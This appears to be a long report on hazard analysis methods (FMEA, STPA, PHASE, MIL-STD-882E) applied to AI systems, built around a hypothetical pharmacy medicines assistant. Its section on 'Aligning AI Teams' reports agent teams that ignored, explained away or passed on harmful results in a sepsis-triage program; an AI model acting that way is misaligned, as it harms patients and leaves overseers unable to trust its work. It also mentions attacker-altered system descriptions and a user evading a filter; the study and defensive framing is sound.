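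Three-quarters of the students who answered the relevant question thought they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP. Menon and Rainer report that all participants in the first workshop considered the discussion after the guide words the most useful part. These are opinions, and neither workshop had a comparison group that looked for hazards without guide words. The groups were small and ran out of time before they could apply every word to every function. Menon and colleagues designed the method partly so that the people most likely to use an assistive robot, who may be old, frail or disabled, could take part, but the groups were not made up of these people.

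To make that easier, Menon and colleagues created a companion method called CHAZOP (creative HAZOP) for improving plain-language stories and descriptions of a robot. EHAZOP participants would then use these texts instead of a technical specification. Fiction writers tried CHAZOP on their own stories at two workshops in Belfast, and most found it helpful. Nobody had yet tested the full process, in which one group writes about a robot and another uses the result to look for hazards.

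The pharmacy chain's safety team could apply the words "more", "late" and "never" to three functions of the medicines assistant.

- **More warnings than the customer expects.** A customer asks how often to take an allergy tablet and gets 14 warnings along with the answer. The ninth is about drowsiness. She stops reading at the third and drives to work.
- **A pharmacist joins later than the customer expects.** A customer has chest pain after taking a new tablet. The assistant asks him three questions and then puts him in a queue for a pharmacist. He waits, although without the app he would have called an ambulance.
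- **The assistant never uses something the customer told it.** A customer mentioned last week that she is pregnant. Today she asks about ibuprofen for back pain and assumes that the assistant will take her pregnancy into account. Each conversation starts afresh, so it doesn't.

In all three examples, the assistant works as designed and everything it tells the customer may be true, so a test that only checked its answers for accuracy could miss these hazards.

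The word "different" is less helpful because an answer about medicines can differ from the right one in countless ways, while the flow in a pipe can deviate from its intended value in only a limited number. Asking "What if the answer were different?" doesn't help the team identify any particular mistake. To find mistakes in the content of answers, the team needs a more detailed source of ideas, such as a list of known drug interactions.

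### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA begins with how something could fail and works forward to the consequences. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the steps:

1. List the functions of a system or part, or the steps of a process.
2. For each one, identify the ways it could go wrong, which are its failure modes.
3. Identify the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
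4. Identify the cause and score how often it is likely to occur from 1 to 10.
5. Identify the controls that could detect the failure and score detection from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.
7. Recommend actions, starting with the failures that have the highest numbers.

The formula is:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The result can range from 1 to 1,000. On the standard detection scale, 1 means the controls will almost certainly catch the failure and 10 means they almost certainly won't. Rismani and colleagues print this scale the other way round, with 10 for the failures most likely to be detected. With their version, the formula would give an easily caught failure a higher priority than a hidden one.

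The pharmacy chain's team could treat each conversation as a process. The customer asks a question, the assistant searches the leaflets and writes an answer, a filter checks it, and the customer reads it. Two rows of the resulting table might look like this:

| | First failure | Second failure |
|---|---|---|
| Process step | Answer a question about combining medicines | Explain how to take a medicine |
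| Failure mode | States that ibuprofen and naproxen are safe together | Leaves out the advice to take ibuprofen with food |
| Effect | Stomach bleeding or kidney damage | Upset stomach |
| Severity | 8 | 4 |
| Cause | The model answers without using the leaflet | The model shortens the leaflet too much |
| Occurrence | 4 | 8 |
| Control | Pharmacists read a small sample of conversations | Pharmacists read a small sample of conversations |
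| Detection | 7 | 7 |
| Risk priority number | 8 × 4 × 7 = 224 | 4 × 8 × 7 = 224 |

The equal totals don't show that the two failures deserve equal attention, because the scores are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The same is true of occurrence. Suppose the team scores a failure 4 for occurrence if it happens in about 10 conversations a month and 8 if it happens in about 1,000. The second failure is then 100 times as common as the first, but in the formula it counts as only twice as common.

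Which risk is larger depends on how much worse the first effect is. Suppose both failures are equally likely to lead to the effects in the table. If the team considers a stomach bleed 100 times as bad as an upset stomach, the two risks are equal. If it considers a bleed 1,000 times as bad, the first risk is ten times as large, because 10 × 1,000 is 10,000 and 1,000 × 1 is 1,000. The risk priority number is 224 in either case.

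Multiplication can also put failures in the wrong order. A failure that could kill someone but is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, less than the 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of a moderately common upset stomach. The 1,000 combinations of scores also produce only 120 different products. The chain's team can avoid the worst of these problems by keeping the three scores visible and dealing with every failure of severity 8 or above, whatever its product.

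Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people at six companies who managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning for their first reactions to FMEA and to STPA, which examines how the parts of a system control one another. The interviews suggested that both methods could give this work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. The participants only imagined using the methods, so the interviews don't show how many hazards either would find.

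Khlaaf has a more fundamental objection to using FMEA for AI. Engineers developed it for hardware, where they know what each part should do and have measured how often it fails. A language model's mistakes are systematic, so it has no such failure rates. FMEA also focuses on individual parts and can overlook failures that arise from the system as a whole. Khlaaf accepts it as one technique within a broader assessment. Khlaaf notes that engineers typically use "software FMEA" for programmable controllers and chips, and suspects that the name has misled people who work on AI.

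Running FMEA on the steps of a process, which Rismani and colleagues' version allows, answers part of this objection. A team could analyse the assembly of a bicycle as well as its tyres. Even without a failure rate for the model's internal parts, the pharmacy chain can ask what happens if the assistant leaves out a warning. It can estimate the occurrence score from past conversations, although the estimate may no longer hold if customers start asking different questions.

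Khlaaf's point about the system as a whole is harder to answer. For example, the parent may get past the filter by not mentioning the child and then halve the adult dose. The search, the answer and the filter would all have worked as intended, so an analysis of how each step could fail might have no row for this case. A careful team could add one, but only after thinking of the whole sequence.

### What lists leave out

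Each of these methods misses certain hazards. A checklist contains only what the people who wrote it knew about and chose to include. Derczynski and colleagues describe the risks of language models as an open class and consider it unreasonable to expect anyone to identify them all. They also left out of their first set of cards any risks that researchers had mentioned without documenting a harm. This keeps out speculation, but it also excludes new kinds of harm until someone documents them. ISO, by contrast, lists machinery hazards without waiting for an accident.

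Guide words work only on the functions that the team has listed. If nobody at the pharmacy chain knows that shop workers read the assistant's answers aloud to customers, nobody will ask what happens when they do so late or too often. Making the list more general doesn't solve this. Khlaaf found that the hazard sources in an earlier analysis of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, were too general to help analysts identify hazards systematically.

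The chain can roughly estimate how many hazards its list is missing by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found about half of all the hazards, there are about 60 in total. The two teams have found 50 between them, so about 10 are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimate is likely to be too low because it assumes that the teams' oversights are unrelated. Two teams of pharmacists will probably overlook many of the same hazards, so the chain would learn more by pairing a team of pharmacists with a team of customers.

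### Language models as assistants

A language model can list many possible hazards in seconds, so some safety engineers have tried using one to help their teams. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT on three increasingly complicated designs for a water heater. They described the heater and the dangerous events, such as water leaving the tank at more than 90°C. They then used guide phrases from STPA to write 78 questions, such as whether the water could get too hot if the controller switched the heater on too early.

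Both researchers, who were experienced in STPA, classified every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. Of the 78 answers, 50 (64%) contained something correct and useful, and 46 contained something incorrect. Only 35% of the words were correct and useful. The share of incorrect words rose as the heater became more complicated, from 11% for the simplest design to 17% and then 36%. Even so, Diemert and Weber found that checking ChatGPT's explanations made them think critically and often led to ideas that weren't in the answers.

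Language models have improved so much since January 2023 that these error rates are a poor guide to current ones. The trial also did not measure how many real hazards ChatGPT would find or miss on its own. Diemert and Weber supplied the dangerous events and told it that there were no others, so it was mostly checking possibilities they had already written down. In preliminary tests without that instruction, it suggested further dangers, such as the water in the tank freezing.

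Later work has given models a more structured role. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a tool that Fraunhofer IKS developed because answers to a simple request for hazards tend to be inconsistent and hard to trace or review. An engineer gives the tool a short description of the system, and the tool turns this into requirements, which the engineer corrects. The tool then uses standard categories to propose hazards, and the engineer removes duplicates and irrelevant entries. Finally, the tool makes a first estimate of how severe, frequent, probable and avoidable each harm would be. The institute does not report how many hazards engineers find with the tool compared with working alone.

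The household-robot program that Chen and colleagues described in 2026 also combines a language model with structure, in this case experts' rules, but their experiment did not show how many hazards the program missed. A team could test completeness by giving a model the description of an older product and counting how many of that product's recorded accidents it predicts. The team would have to use accidents that were not in the model's training data, because otherwise the model might be repeating them from that data.

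If the model behind the pharmacy chain's assistant has wrongly learned that two medicines are safe together, it may give customers that answer and also omit the combination when asked to list the assistant's hazards. A different model may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. The chain's pharmacists and published lists of drug interactions are therefore better checks on this kind of error. A model may be more useful for suggesting how customers might misunderstand or misuse a correct answer.

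## Finding hazards in how a system is controlled

Engineers use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to catch cases that FMEA can easily miss, such as the parent who gets past the filter and halves the adult dose. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed".

A presentation from INCOSE, an international society of systems engineers, gives the example of a spacecraft whose software registered a landing too early and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The engines worked as commanded, so more reliable engines would not have saved the spacecraft.

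Engineers who use STPA treat safety as a matter of control. Accidents happen when the people, organisations and machines that have to keep a system out of dangerous states don't control it adequately. The analysis has four steps, which the pharmacy chain's safety team can apply to its medicines assistant.

### The four steps

The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent. A loss can be damage to anything that matters to the people affected, so the list may go well beyond injuries. The chain's team chooses two: a customer is injured or dies, and a customer's health information reaches strangers.

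The team then describes the hazards, or dangerous states of the system, that could lead to these losses. Guidance from the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, excludes the failure of a single element, so "The filter misses a question" doesn't qualify. The team writes down two hazards that could lead to injury:

- H1: The app gives advice that is unsafe for the person who will take the medicine.
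- H2: Someone who needs urgent care is waiting for help in the app.

For each hazard, the team assumes the worst plausible conditions outside the system. For H1, it assumes that the customer has the medicine at home, believes the advice and has weak kidneys. The team doesn't estimate how probable these conditions are, whereas FMEA would require a score.

In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Arrows pointing down are control actions, such as an order or a setting, and arrows pointing up are feedback. Each controller has a process model, its information about what it controls. A pharmacist's process model is a mental picture of the customer, and the filter's is whatever its program has extracted from the text. Thomas (2013) notes that accidents often occur when a process model is wrong.

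The table describes the chain's diagram from top to bottom.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines regulator | The product team | Sets rules; orders changes | Incident reports from the chain |
| Product team | The model and the filter | Chooses the model's version; writes its instructions; sets the filter's threshold | Complaints and a sample of conversations |
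| Pharmacist | Individual conversations | Takes over; hands back | The text of the conversation |
| Filter | The model's answers | Stops an answer; calls a pharmacist | The customer's latest message and the draft answer |
| Model | The advice that the customer sees | Recommends; warns; declines | What the customer types |

The customer is below all of these and decides what to swallow. No arrow leads back up from that decision, because the chain doesn't learn what customers took or whether it made them ill unless they tell it. The team can see this gap in the diagram before anyone is harmed.

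In the third step, the team asks when each control action would lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways, and the table gives an example of each. Each entry has to state the context, because the same action is often safe in other circumstances.

| How the action is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not take a necessary action | The filter does not stop an answer that states a dose when the medicine is for a child under 12 | H1 |
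| The controller takes an unsafe action | The product team installs a new version of the model when nobody has tested it on questions from pregnant customers | H1 |
| The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pharmacist takes over 20 minutes after a customer reports an overdose | H2 |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The pharmacist hands a conversation back to the model before asking what else the customer takes | H1 |

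The diagram has 12 control actions, so the team has 12 × 4 = 48 questions to consider. A few won't apply, because an action such as stopping an answer has no duration. The number is manageable even though customers can type anything. But the team also has to think of the contexts in which an action would be unsafe. A recommendation could be unsafe in thousands of contexts, and the diagram doesn't list them, so the team still needs its pharmacists and its lists of drug interactions.

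The fourth step is to work out loss scenarios, which describe how each unsafe control action could come about. Suppose a parent asks at 11 pm for a four-year-old's dose, and the filter stops the answer. The parent then asks for the adult dose. The filter works as its designers specified, but it checks each message separately, so its process model now wrongly omits the child. It lets the answer through, and the parent halves the dose.

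The team uses this scenario to write a safety requirement. Once a customer has asked for a dose for a child under 12, the app must not state any dose of that medicine for the rest of the session, and must offer a pharmacist or, at night, the number of a medical helpline. Testers can check this with scripted conversations. However, the rule also stops a parent who also has a fever from looking up an adult dose, and a parent can get around it by starting a new session. The team therefore adds the rule to the diagram and repeats the analysis.

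*RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to programs that learn by trial and error, treats writing safety requirements as a fifth step. Beginners can get stuck on the fourth, writing loss scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposed a more formal way to write them, partly to help these beginners and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

### PHASE, an adaptation for AI

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied the four steps to three AI systems. The first, developed at a Dutch hospital, uses linear regression, a simple statistical method, to warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The second, from a Canadian research project, is a program that learns to set insulin doses for people with diabetes and delivers them without a human decision. The third is an image generator that artists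 use for storyboards, the rough sketches that precede a film. They turned what they learned into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

PHASE changes the first step most. Analysts consider losses of performance, such as wasted time, and social losses, such as loss of privacy or creativity, alongside deaths and injuries. The guideline recommends listing four to six losses and never more than ten. Analysts also set boundaries around activities, such as collecting data or using the product, instead of around the model. Rismani and colleagues chose activities because developers control the data and the design but have little control over what a model learns. For the image generator, they found the boundary "use of the demo" too vague and narrowed it to making and publishing one storyboard, where people can control the prompts, the filters and the decision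 to publish.

In the second step, a component's place in the diagram depends on whether people must act on its output. If doctors may ignore the sepsis alarm, it is feedback to them, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm system is effectively their controller and belongs above them. The medicines assistant could also occupy either place. A shop worker who glances at its answer and then asks a pharmacist is still in charge, but if the worker must read out whatever the app displays, the assistant is effectively the controller.

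Rismani and colleagues needed few changes for the third step. Many of the unsafe control actions they found were malfunctions, such as an insulin pump releasing too little insulin. Others were poor design decisions or misuse, such as a filter threshold that lets harmful images through. The rest came from poor coordination, such as when developers receive incomplete safety requirements.

For the fourth step, PHASE adds loss scenarios in which a system's capabilities change faster than its safeguards, whether through retraining, an update or a wider range of uses. Suppose the pharmacy chain replaces its model, which answered poorly in Polish, with a new version that answers fluently. Polish-speaking customers start to rely on it, but the filter recognises dangerous questions only in English. The app is now more dangerous, although none of its components has got worse. Programmers can list the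 functions that an update adds to ordinary software because they wrote them, but the chain may learn of a language model's new ability only when customers use it.

Rismani and colleagues claim four benefits for PHASE:

- It helps analysts find hazards at the level of the whole system. An accuracy test of the sepsis model could produce acceptable results while doctors misread its alarms.
- It brings social causes and social harms into the analysis. Analysts can still leave a harm out, but the omission is visible to anyone who reads the list of losses.
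- It connects a harm to the people who can prevent it. After a wrong diagnosis, analysts can trace the problem to the data team, the model or a doctor's misunderstanding of the alarm, or to several of these at once.
- It gives analysts a way to follow changes over time, by updating the diagram when the model, its users or the organisation changes.

These claims rest on the researchers' reflections on three analyses, which they checked against the literature and with experts. They also taught the guideline to graduate students and revised it in response. In their analysis of the artificial pancreas in operation, they found 17 unsafe control actions. None directly concerned a social or ethical risk, even though the patient's quality of life was on the list of losses. They acknowledge that diagrams of control and feedback don't capture joint decisions or social influence well, and that another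 analyst might choose different losses and boundaries. They suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis separately and compare results.

### STPA and FMEA on the same product

The image-generation case came from an earlier study, *Beyond the ML Model*, in which Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) also tried FMEA. They first gathered information from workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who developed, evaluated or managed image generators. They then used both methods on three stages of a product's life. The six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours each, not counting the workshops and interviews.

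| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) | Example from STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 | The responsible-AI team sends its filtering requirements to the product team too late |
| Combining the model with filters in a product | 14 | 16 | New filters block most of the prompts that users want to enter |
| Making a storyboard with the product | 11 | 9 | The client tells the filmmaker too late what the video should contain |

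Each method produced 47 entries, but the tie means little because the researchers intended the analyses as illustrations and stopped before the lists were complete. With each method, they found that a filter meant to remove languages other than English from the training data might also remove new English words. Such words often originate in marginalised groups, so the generator might not recognise words that artists from those groups use. The researchers knew of no previous discussion of this problem.

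Only STPA led the researchers to hazards in how teams worked together, such as the late filtering requirements. It also revealed missing feedback, because in the arrangement they analysed, the product team adjusted the image model without seeing the results from filters another team had designed. FMEA was especially thorough on processes with definite steps. The researchers suggest starting STPA earlier in development, because changing how teams and components interact is often harder than changing a single component.

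The same person led all six analyses using the same information, so ideas from one method could easily have influenced another, a weakness the researchers could hardly avoid. All of the researchers had less than ten years' experience in safety engineering, and the people who built the image generators did not carry out the analyses. The researchers checked their findings against published work, but this can't confirm a hazard that nobody has written about. They also point out that validation is hard in principle, because the analysis predicts events that have not yet happened.

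### What practitioners thought in 2022

Companies have to be willing to spend those hours. Rismani and colleagues explored this in 30 interviews about FMEA and STPA between June and August 2022. The participants were 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and only two engineers. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes and discussed it with them for about another ten.

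Many participants liked that STPA starts with people, their values and what they could lose. They also found it helpful to be prompted with the four ways an action can be unsafe. One research scientist thought the method would show several places to intervene. Another had noticed that colleagues tended to look for a single chain of causes and fix it at one point.

Participants doubted that either method would work for a model with no defined application, or with many, such as a large language model or an image generator. Without the app, the pharmacy chain's diagram would have no pharmacist to take over, no customer with a particular illness and no context in which to judge whether an action comes too late. A company that sells only the model could still analyse its own decisions, such as when to release a new version, but it would have to guess at much of the rest. Some participants also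 found it hard to draw a control structure for the model itself, because its functions don't correspond to separate parts. An ethicist warned that a diagram would replace social relationships with inadequate stand-ins.

The organisational obstacles were at least as serious. Product teams earned credit for launching products, and risk assessments could delay a launch. Some ethics reviews were voluntary. People who found a risk did not always have the power to get it fixed, and it wasn't always clear who was responsible for an assessment. One product manager thought companies "would need to hire an entirely new type of person" to use these methods. Participants expected STPA to take more work than FMEA, which resembled their existing practices. They wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they tried it.

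An analyst can represent some of these obstacles in the diagram. For example, a reviewer who can't delay a launch appears as a box that receives feedback but has no control action going out. The company still has to give that reviewer some authority to fix the problem. The interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and attitudes in the industry may have changed considerably since.

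### Language models as STPA analysts

Much of STPA consists of going through combinations, which a language model can do quickly. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyse an assistant that recommends walking trails, which they chose because it seems harmless. The assistant consists of a language model, instructions and a connection to a database of trails.

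The researchers and the model identified 20 groups of people or organisations with an interest in the assistant, including local businesses and the bodies that manage the trails. They derived 145 losses from these groups, and 1,159 hazards from the losses. The model went through all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2. It then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. One was that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. The researchers say they would not have anticipated this hazard without the analysis.

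The existing assistant had few safeguards to examine, so Hong and colleagues used STPA to design new ones. For one hazard, the lack of monitoring, they considered a dashboard showing how well the assistant was working. When they examined that design, they realised that nothing ensured anyone would look at the dashboard, or keep looking after too many false alarms, so they added automatic alerts, a procedure for reducing false alarms and a person who would check in with the dashboard's operator every month.

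Hong and colleagues' total of 145 losses is more than 14 times the maximum that PHASE recommends. They found that the analysis could quickly become unmanageable, and they worked out safeguards for only three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, lack of monitoring and the inability to withdraw consent. They did not work out safeguards for recommending trails in dangerous conditions, which could get someone killed. A model makes it easy to produce a long list, but people then have to decide which entries matter. Hong and colleagues say developers should make that judgement and warn against relying too heavily on the model.

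*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that addresses a different weakness, which is that a model may skip something. A language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates an empty slot for each of the four ways that each control action can be unsafe. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This guarantees that the model considers every combination in the control structure, but if the model leaves out a controller, the software creates no slots for it.

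The number of unsafe control actions identified varied widely between models. Tetteh and colleagues tested five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Repeated runs with the same model usually gave similar numbers, so a team that used only one model might wrongly conclude that its list was complete. The researchers did not establish how many of the entries described real dangers, so a longer list isn't necessarily better. Both models are well behind the current ones.

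Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself. Its controllers include the language model, the software that checks the model's output and the engineer who can override those checks. The hazards they found include a report that someone emails while it still contains known errors, an analysis whose model version nobody recorded, and a system description that an attacker has altered to steer the results. From these they derived eight rules for running such a tool:

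1. Log every call to the model.
2. Record the settings of every run.
3. Record which model and version produced each result.
4. Store only coded fingerprints of the text by default, to protect sensitive data.
5. Record which set of rules was in force.
6. Compare different models' results by meaning, so that two names for the same controller don't count as a disagreement.
7. Block the distribution of a report until it passes the checks or an engineer records a reason for overriding them.
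8. Treat the system description as untrusted.

To see whether a model could find these rules independently, the researchers had the tool analyse its own design and searched the results for matching words. Two strong models together covered all eight rules and two weaker ones covered three, but the models had the rules in their instructions, so this was a poor test of independent discovery. Three runs without any rules are more convincing, and in these the weaker pair covered an average of 4.7 of the eight. A separate set of 21 rules about the quality of the analysis, such as not inventing safety standards, raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to provoke bad practice.

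### When every agent does its own job

STPA's premise is that a system can be unsafe even when each component does what it should. An experiment with teams of AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through a task by themselves, provides some evidence for this. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a project manager agent divided the job into eight modules and gave each to a different coder agent. All nine agents ran on the same model, and the coders could not message one another.

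The agents' two goals were for the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. No program could achieve both goals, so the agents had to decide how far to favour one over the other.

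The teams favoured the budget much more than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs, by about 59 percentage points on average. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so the gap did not grow with capability in general. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent.

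Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the complete program was safe. When they noticed a harmful result, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's problem. It is usually good for an agent to keep to its assigned task, since one that changes whatever it likes can also cause harm, but here it meant that no agent was responsible for the whole program.

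Adding a reviewer for each module did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. On the sepsis task, the only reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the complete program and to make one coder responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file.

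Nobody used STPA in this experiment, but a control diagram of the original team would show that each module has a coder in charge of it while no one is explicitly responsible for the safety of the finished program. The pharmacy chain could create the same problem by having one agent search the leaflets, a second write the answer and a third simplify the wording. If the third removes a warning to make the answer shorter, each agent has still done its job. Before dividing the work this way, the chain's team could add the agents to its diagram and check which of them has the authority to put the warning back.

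### Whether STPA prevents harm

The evidence for STPA mostly concerns which hazards analysts find with it. Kim, in a presentation on using the method for subsea equipment, describes an experiment in which Japan's space agency applied STPA to an unmanned spacecraft. Analysts using STPA found everything that had been found by fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They also found further scenarios involving design flaws, software errors and hazardous interactions. The experiment supports the view that STPA finds more kinds of hazard, at least for spacecraft, but it doesn't show how many accidents the extra findings prevented.

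No published trial appears to have compared later harm from AI products whose makers used STPA with harm from similar products whose makers did not. One reason may be that serious harm is too rare to measure easily. Suppose a medicines assistant has a million conversations a month and causes one serious injury per million, or about 12 a year. If STPA halved that rate, we would expect about 12 injuries a year from an assistant developed without STPA and six from one developed with it. But two assistants with the same underlying rate of 12 a year would differ by six or more about a quarter of the time by chance. A convincing trial would need many assistants or many years, and the models would probably change several times in the meantime.

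A cheaper trial could measure how well teams predict hazards. Some of a company's product teams would use STPA and others their usual method, and every team would file its list of hazards before launch. A year later, independent reviewers would count how many of the recorded incidents and near misses each team had predicted. They would also need to count false leads, because a team that lists 1,159 hazards will have predicted almost everything. Even a team that predicted well might not have prevented much if it lacked the time or authority to fix the hazards it found.

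## Estimating how likely and how severe the harm is

Once a team has listed the hazards, it estimates how severe and how probable the resulting harms are, so that it can decide which hazards to deal with first and which it can tolerate.

### The elements of risk

Severity is hard to estimate because one hazard can have many outcomes. In its practical guide to ISO 12100, ISO gives the example of a cut, which can kill if it turns septic or severs an artery. ISO suggests estimating the risk for a range of outcomes and using the highest, since an engineer who always chose the worst outcome would rate almost every hazard as fatal, and one who always chose the most likely might record only a minor injury. For a customer who takes ibuprofen with naproxen, the outcomes range from an upset stomach to a fatal bleed.

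Engineers can judge how severe a machine's hazards are partly by their energy, since a hazard with less energy usually does less damage. A sentence has no comparable property. For example, "Yes, you can take those together" may be harmless or lethal, depending on the medicines and the person.

ISO's three parts of probability also apply to the pharmacy chain's medicines assistant. Customers are exposed when they ask about something the model may get wrong, the hazardous event is a wrong answer, and customers can avoid the harm by doubting the answer, reading the leaflet or asking someone else.

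Harm that builds up over time has to be estimated differently. People can injure their backs by lifting one load that is too heavy or by lifting light loads repeatedly, and with repeated lifting the probability of injury depends on the total dose. ISO notes that a manufacturer can usually supply only emission data, such as a machine's noise level, and that the machine's user has to work out the dose. Similarly, a customer might take painkillers every day for months after a series of answers that were each reasonable, and the chain would have no record of the total dose.

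Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) adds that severity should include how many people could be exposed. Few people work near a robot arm, but everyone who asks the assistant a particular question may get the same wrong answer.

ISO doesn't expect different teams to reach identical estimates. In its view, the benefits come from "the discipline of the process rather than the precision of the results".

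### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

The most complete published example for a language model is *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI assessed Codex, the code-writing model that programmers used through GitHub Copilot.

An engineer who assesses a robot arm already knows roughly what it can do and how it fails. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the researchers tested its capabilities before rating any risks. Codex could keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It failed every task that required parts of a program to run at the same time without interfering with one another. It could often write a single function, but not a program with several modules. Changing one word of the request often determined whether the code was correct.

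The researchers used these results to judge probabilities. One entry in their sample table concerns hostile states or political groups using Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems. The researchers rated this catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could write only short, tightly specified pieces of code. They expected the risk to grow as the model advanced. By 2026, the teams of agents that Srinivasan and colleagues tested were writing eight-module programs, so a rating based on what a model can't do needs rechecking with every new version.

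Khlaaf and colleagues looked for hazards from six sources: applications, alignment with the user's intentions, the design and implementation of the system, regulation and law, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They then defined four losses:

- **Direct harm** includes physical and psychological injury, damage to property or the environment, and infringement of human rights.
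- **Incitement, manipulation or radicalization** leads someone to harm themselves or others, or draws people into extremism.
- **Discriminatory harm** helps to perpetuate systemic harm against a group.
- **Consequential error** happens when people or institutions make mistakes that reduce someone's quality of life, for example because of false beliefs. A wrong answer about who a celebrity is dating doesn't count.

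For the medicines assistant, false reassurance about two painkillers would be a consequential error that could become direct harm.

To rate severity and probability, Khlaaf and colleagues adapted the US military standard MIL-STD-882E (Department of Defense, *System Safety*, 2012). The current version is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, assessments under the standard must cover risks from artificial intelligence. The table compares the main severity criteria, leaving out environmental damage.

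| Category | MIL-STD-882E (2012) | Codex analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million | Death, permanent total disability, direct harm or loss of the system |
| 2, Critical | Permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million | Permanent partial disability; injury, manipulation or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; consequential error affecting many people |
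| 3, Marginal (Codex: Major) | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day, or a loss of at least $100,000 | Injury to a few people, or consequential error affecting them |
| 4, Negligible (Codex: Minor) | Injury or illness that costs no working days, or a smaller loss | Injury or consequential error with no long-term harm |

Categories 1 and 3 of the Codex scale overlap. Category 1 includes "direct harm", which the researchers define so broadly that it covers injuries that would also fit category 3. Two assessors could therefore read the table correctly and still rate the same injury two categories apart.

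The hazard risk index is a code that combines a severity number with a probability letter and determines who may accept the risk. The next table gives the decisions from the Codex analysis alongside numerical levels from an appendix to MIL-STD-882E, which offers them only as guidance.

| Probability level | Example from MIL-STD-882E | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
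| A, Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable with review |
| B, Probable | From 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| C, Occasional | From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable |
| D, Remote | From 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |
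| E, Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means the company must stop operations and fix the problem immediately. If a risk is "undesirable", upper management decides whether to accept it. The military standard has its own four bands, from high to low. The Codex bands are one step stricter than these for 2D, 3A and 3C.

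Two other entries in the sample table concern Codex's ordinary use. In one, Codex writes biased code, such as a program that assumes there are only two genders and so misgenders people. In the other, a programmer gives Codex buggy code and it adds more defects, which could make the finished software insecure. Both hazards are rated 2B (unacceptable) before controls such as filters and documentation, and 2C (undesirable) after them. Someone in upper management would have had to accept these risks, but the table has no column for that decision.

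Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always get quantitative data, so the letter ratings are largely judgements informed by the capability tests. They don't report how often Codex wrote biased code. They also considered how a harm is distributed, since it may fall mostly on one group. The index has no place for this, so they could only add a note to the entry on bias.

### What the team counts

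The pharmacy chain's team tries to quantify each stage of one hazard, in which the assistant wrongly tells a customer that two medicines are safe together. All the figures are invented.

| Stage | Element of risk | Share of the previous row | Number a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | | | 1,000,000 |
| The customer asks about combining medicines | Exposure | 1 in 200 | 5,000 |
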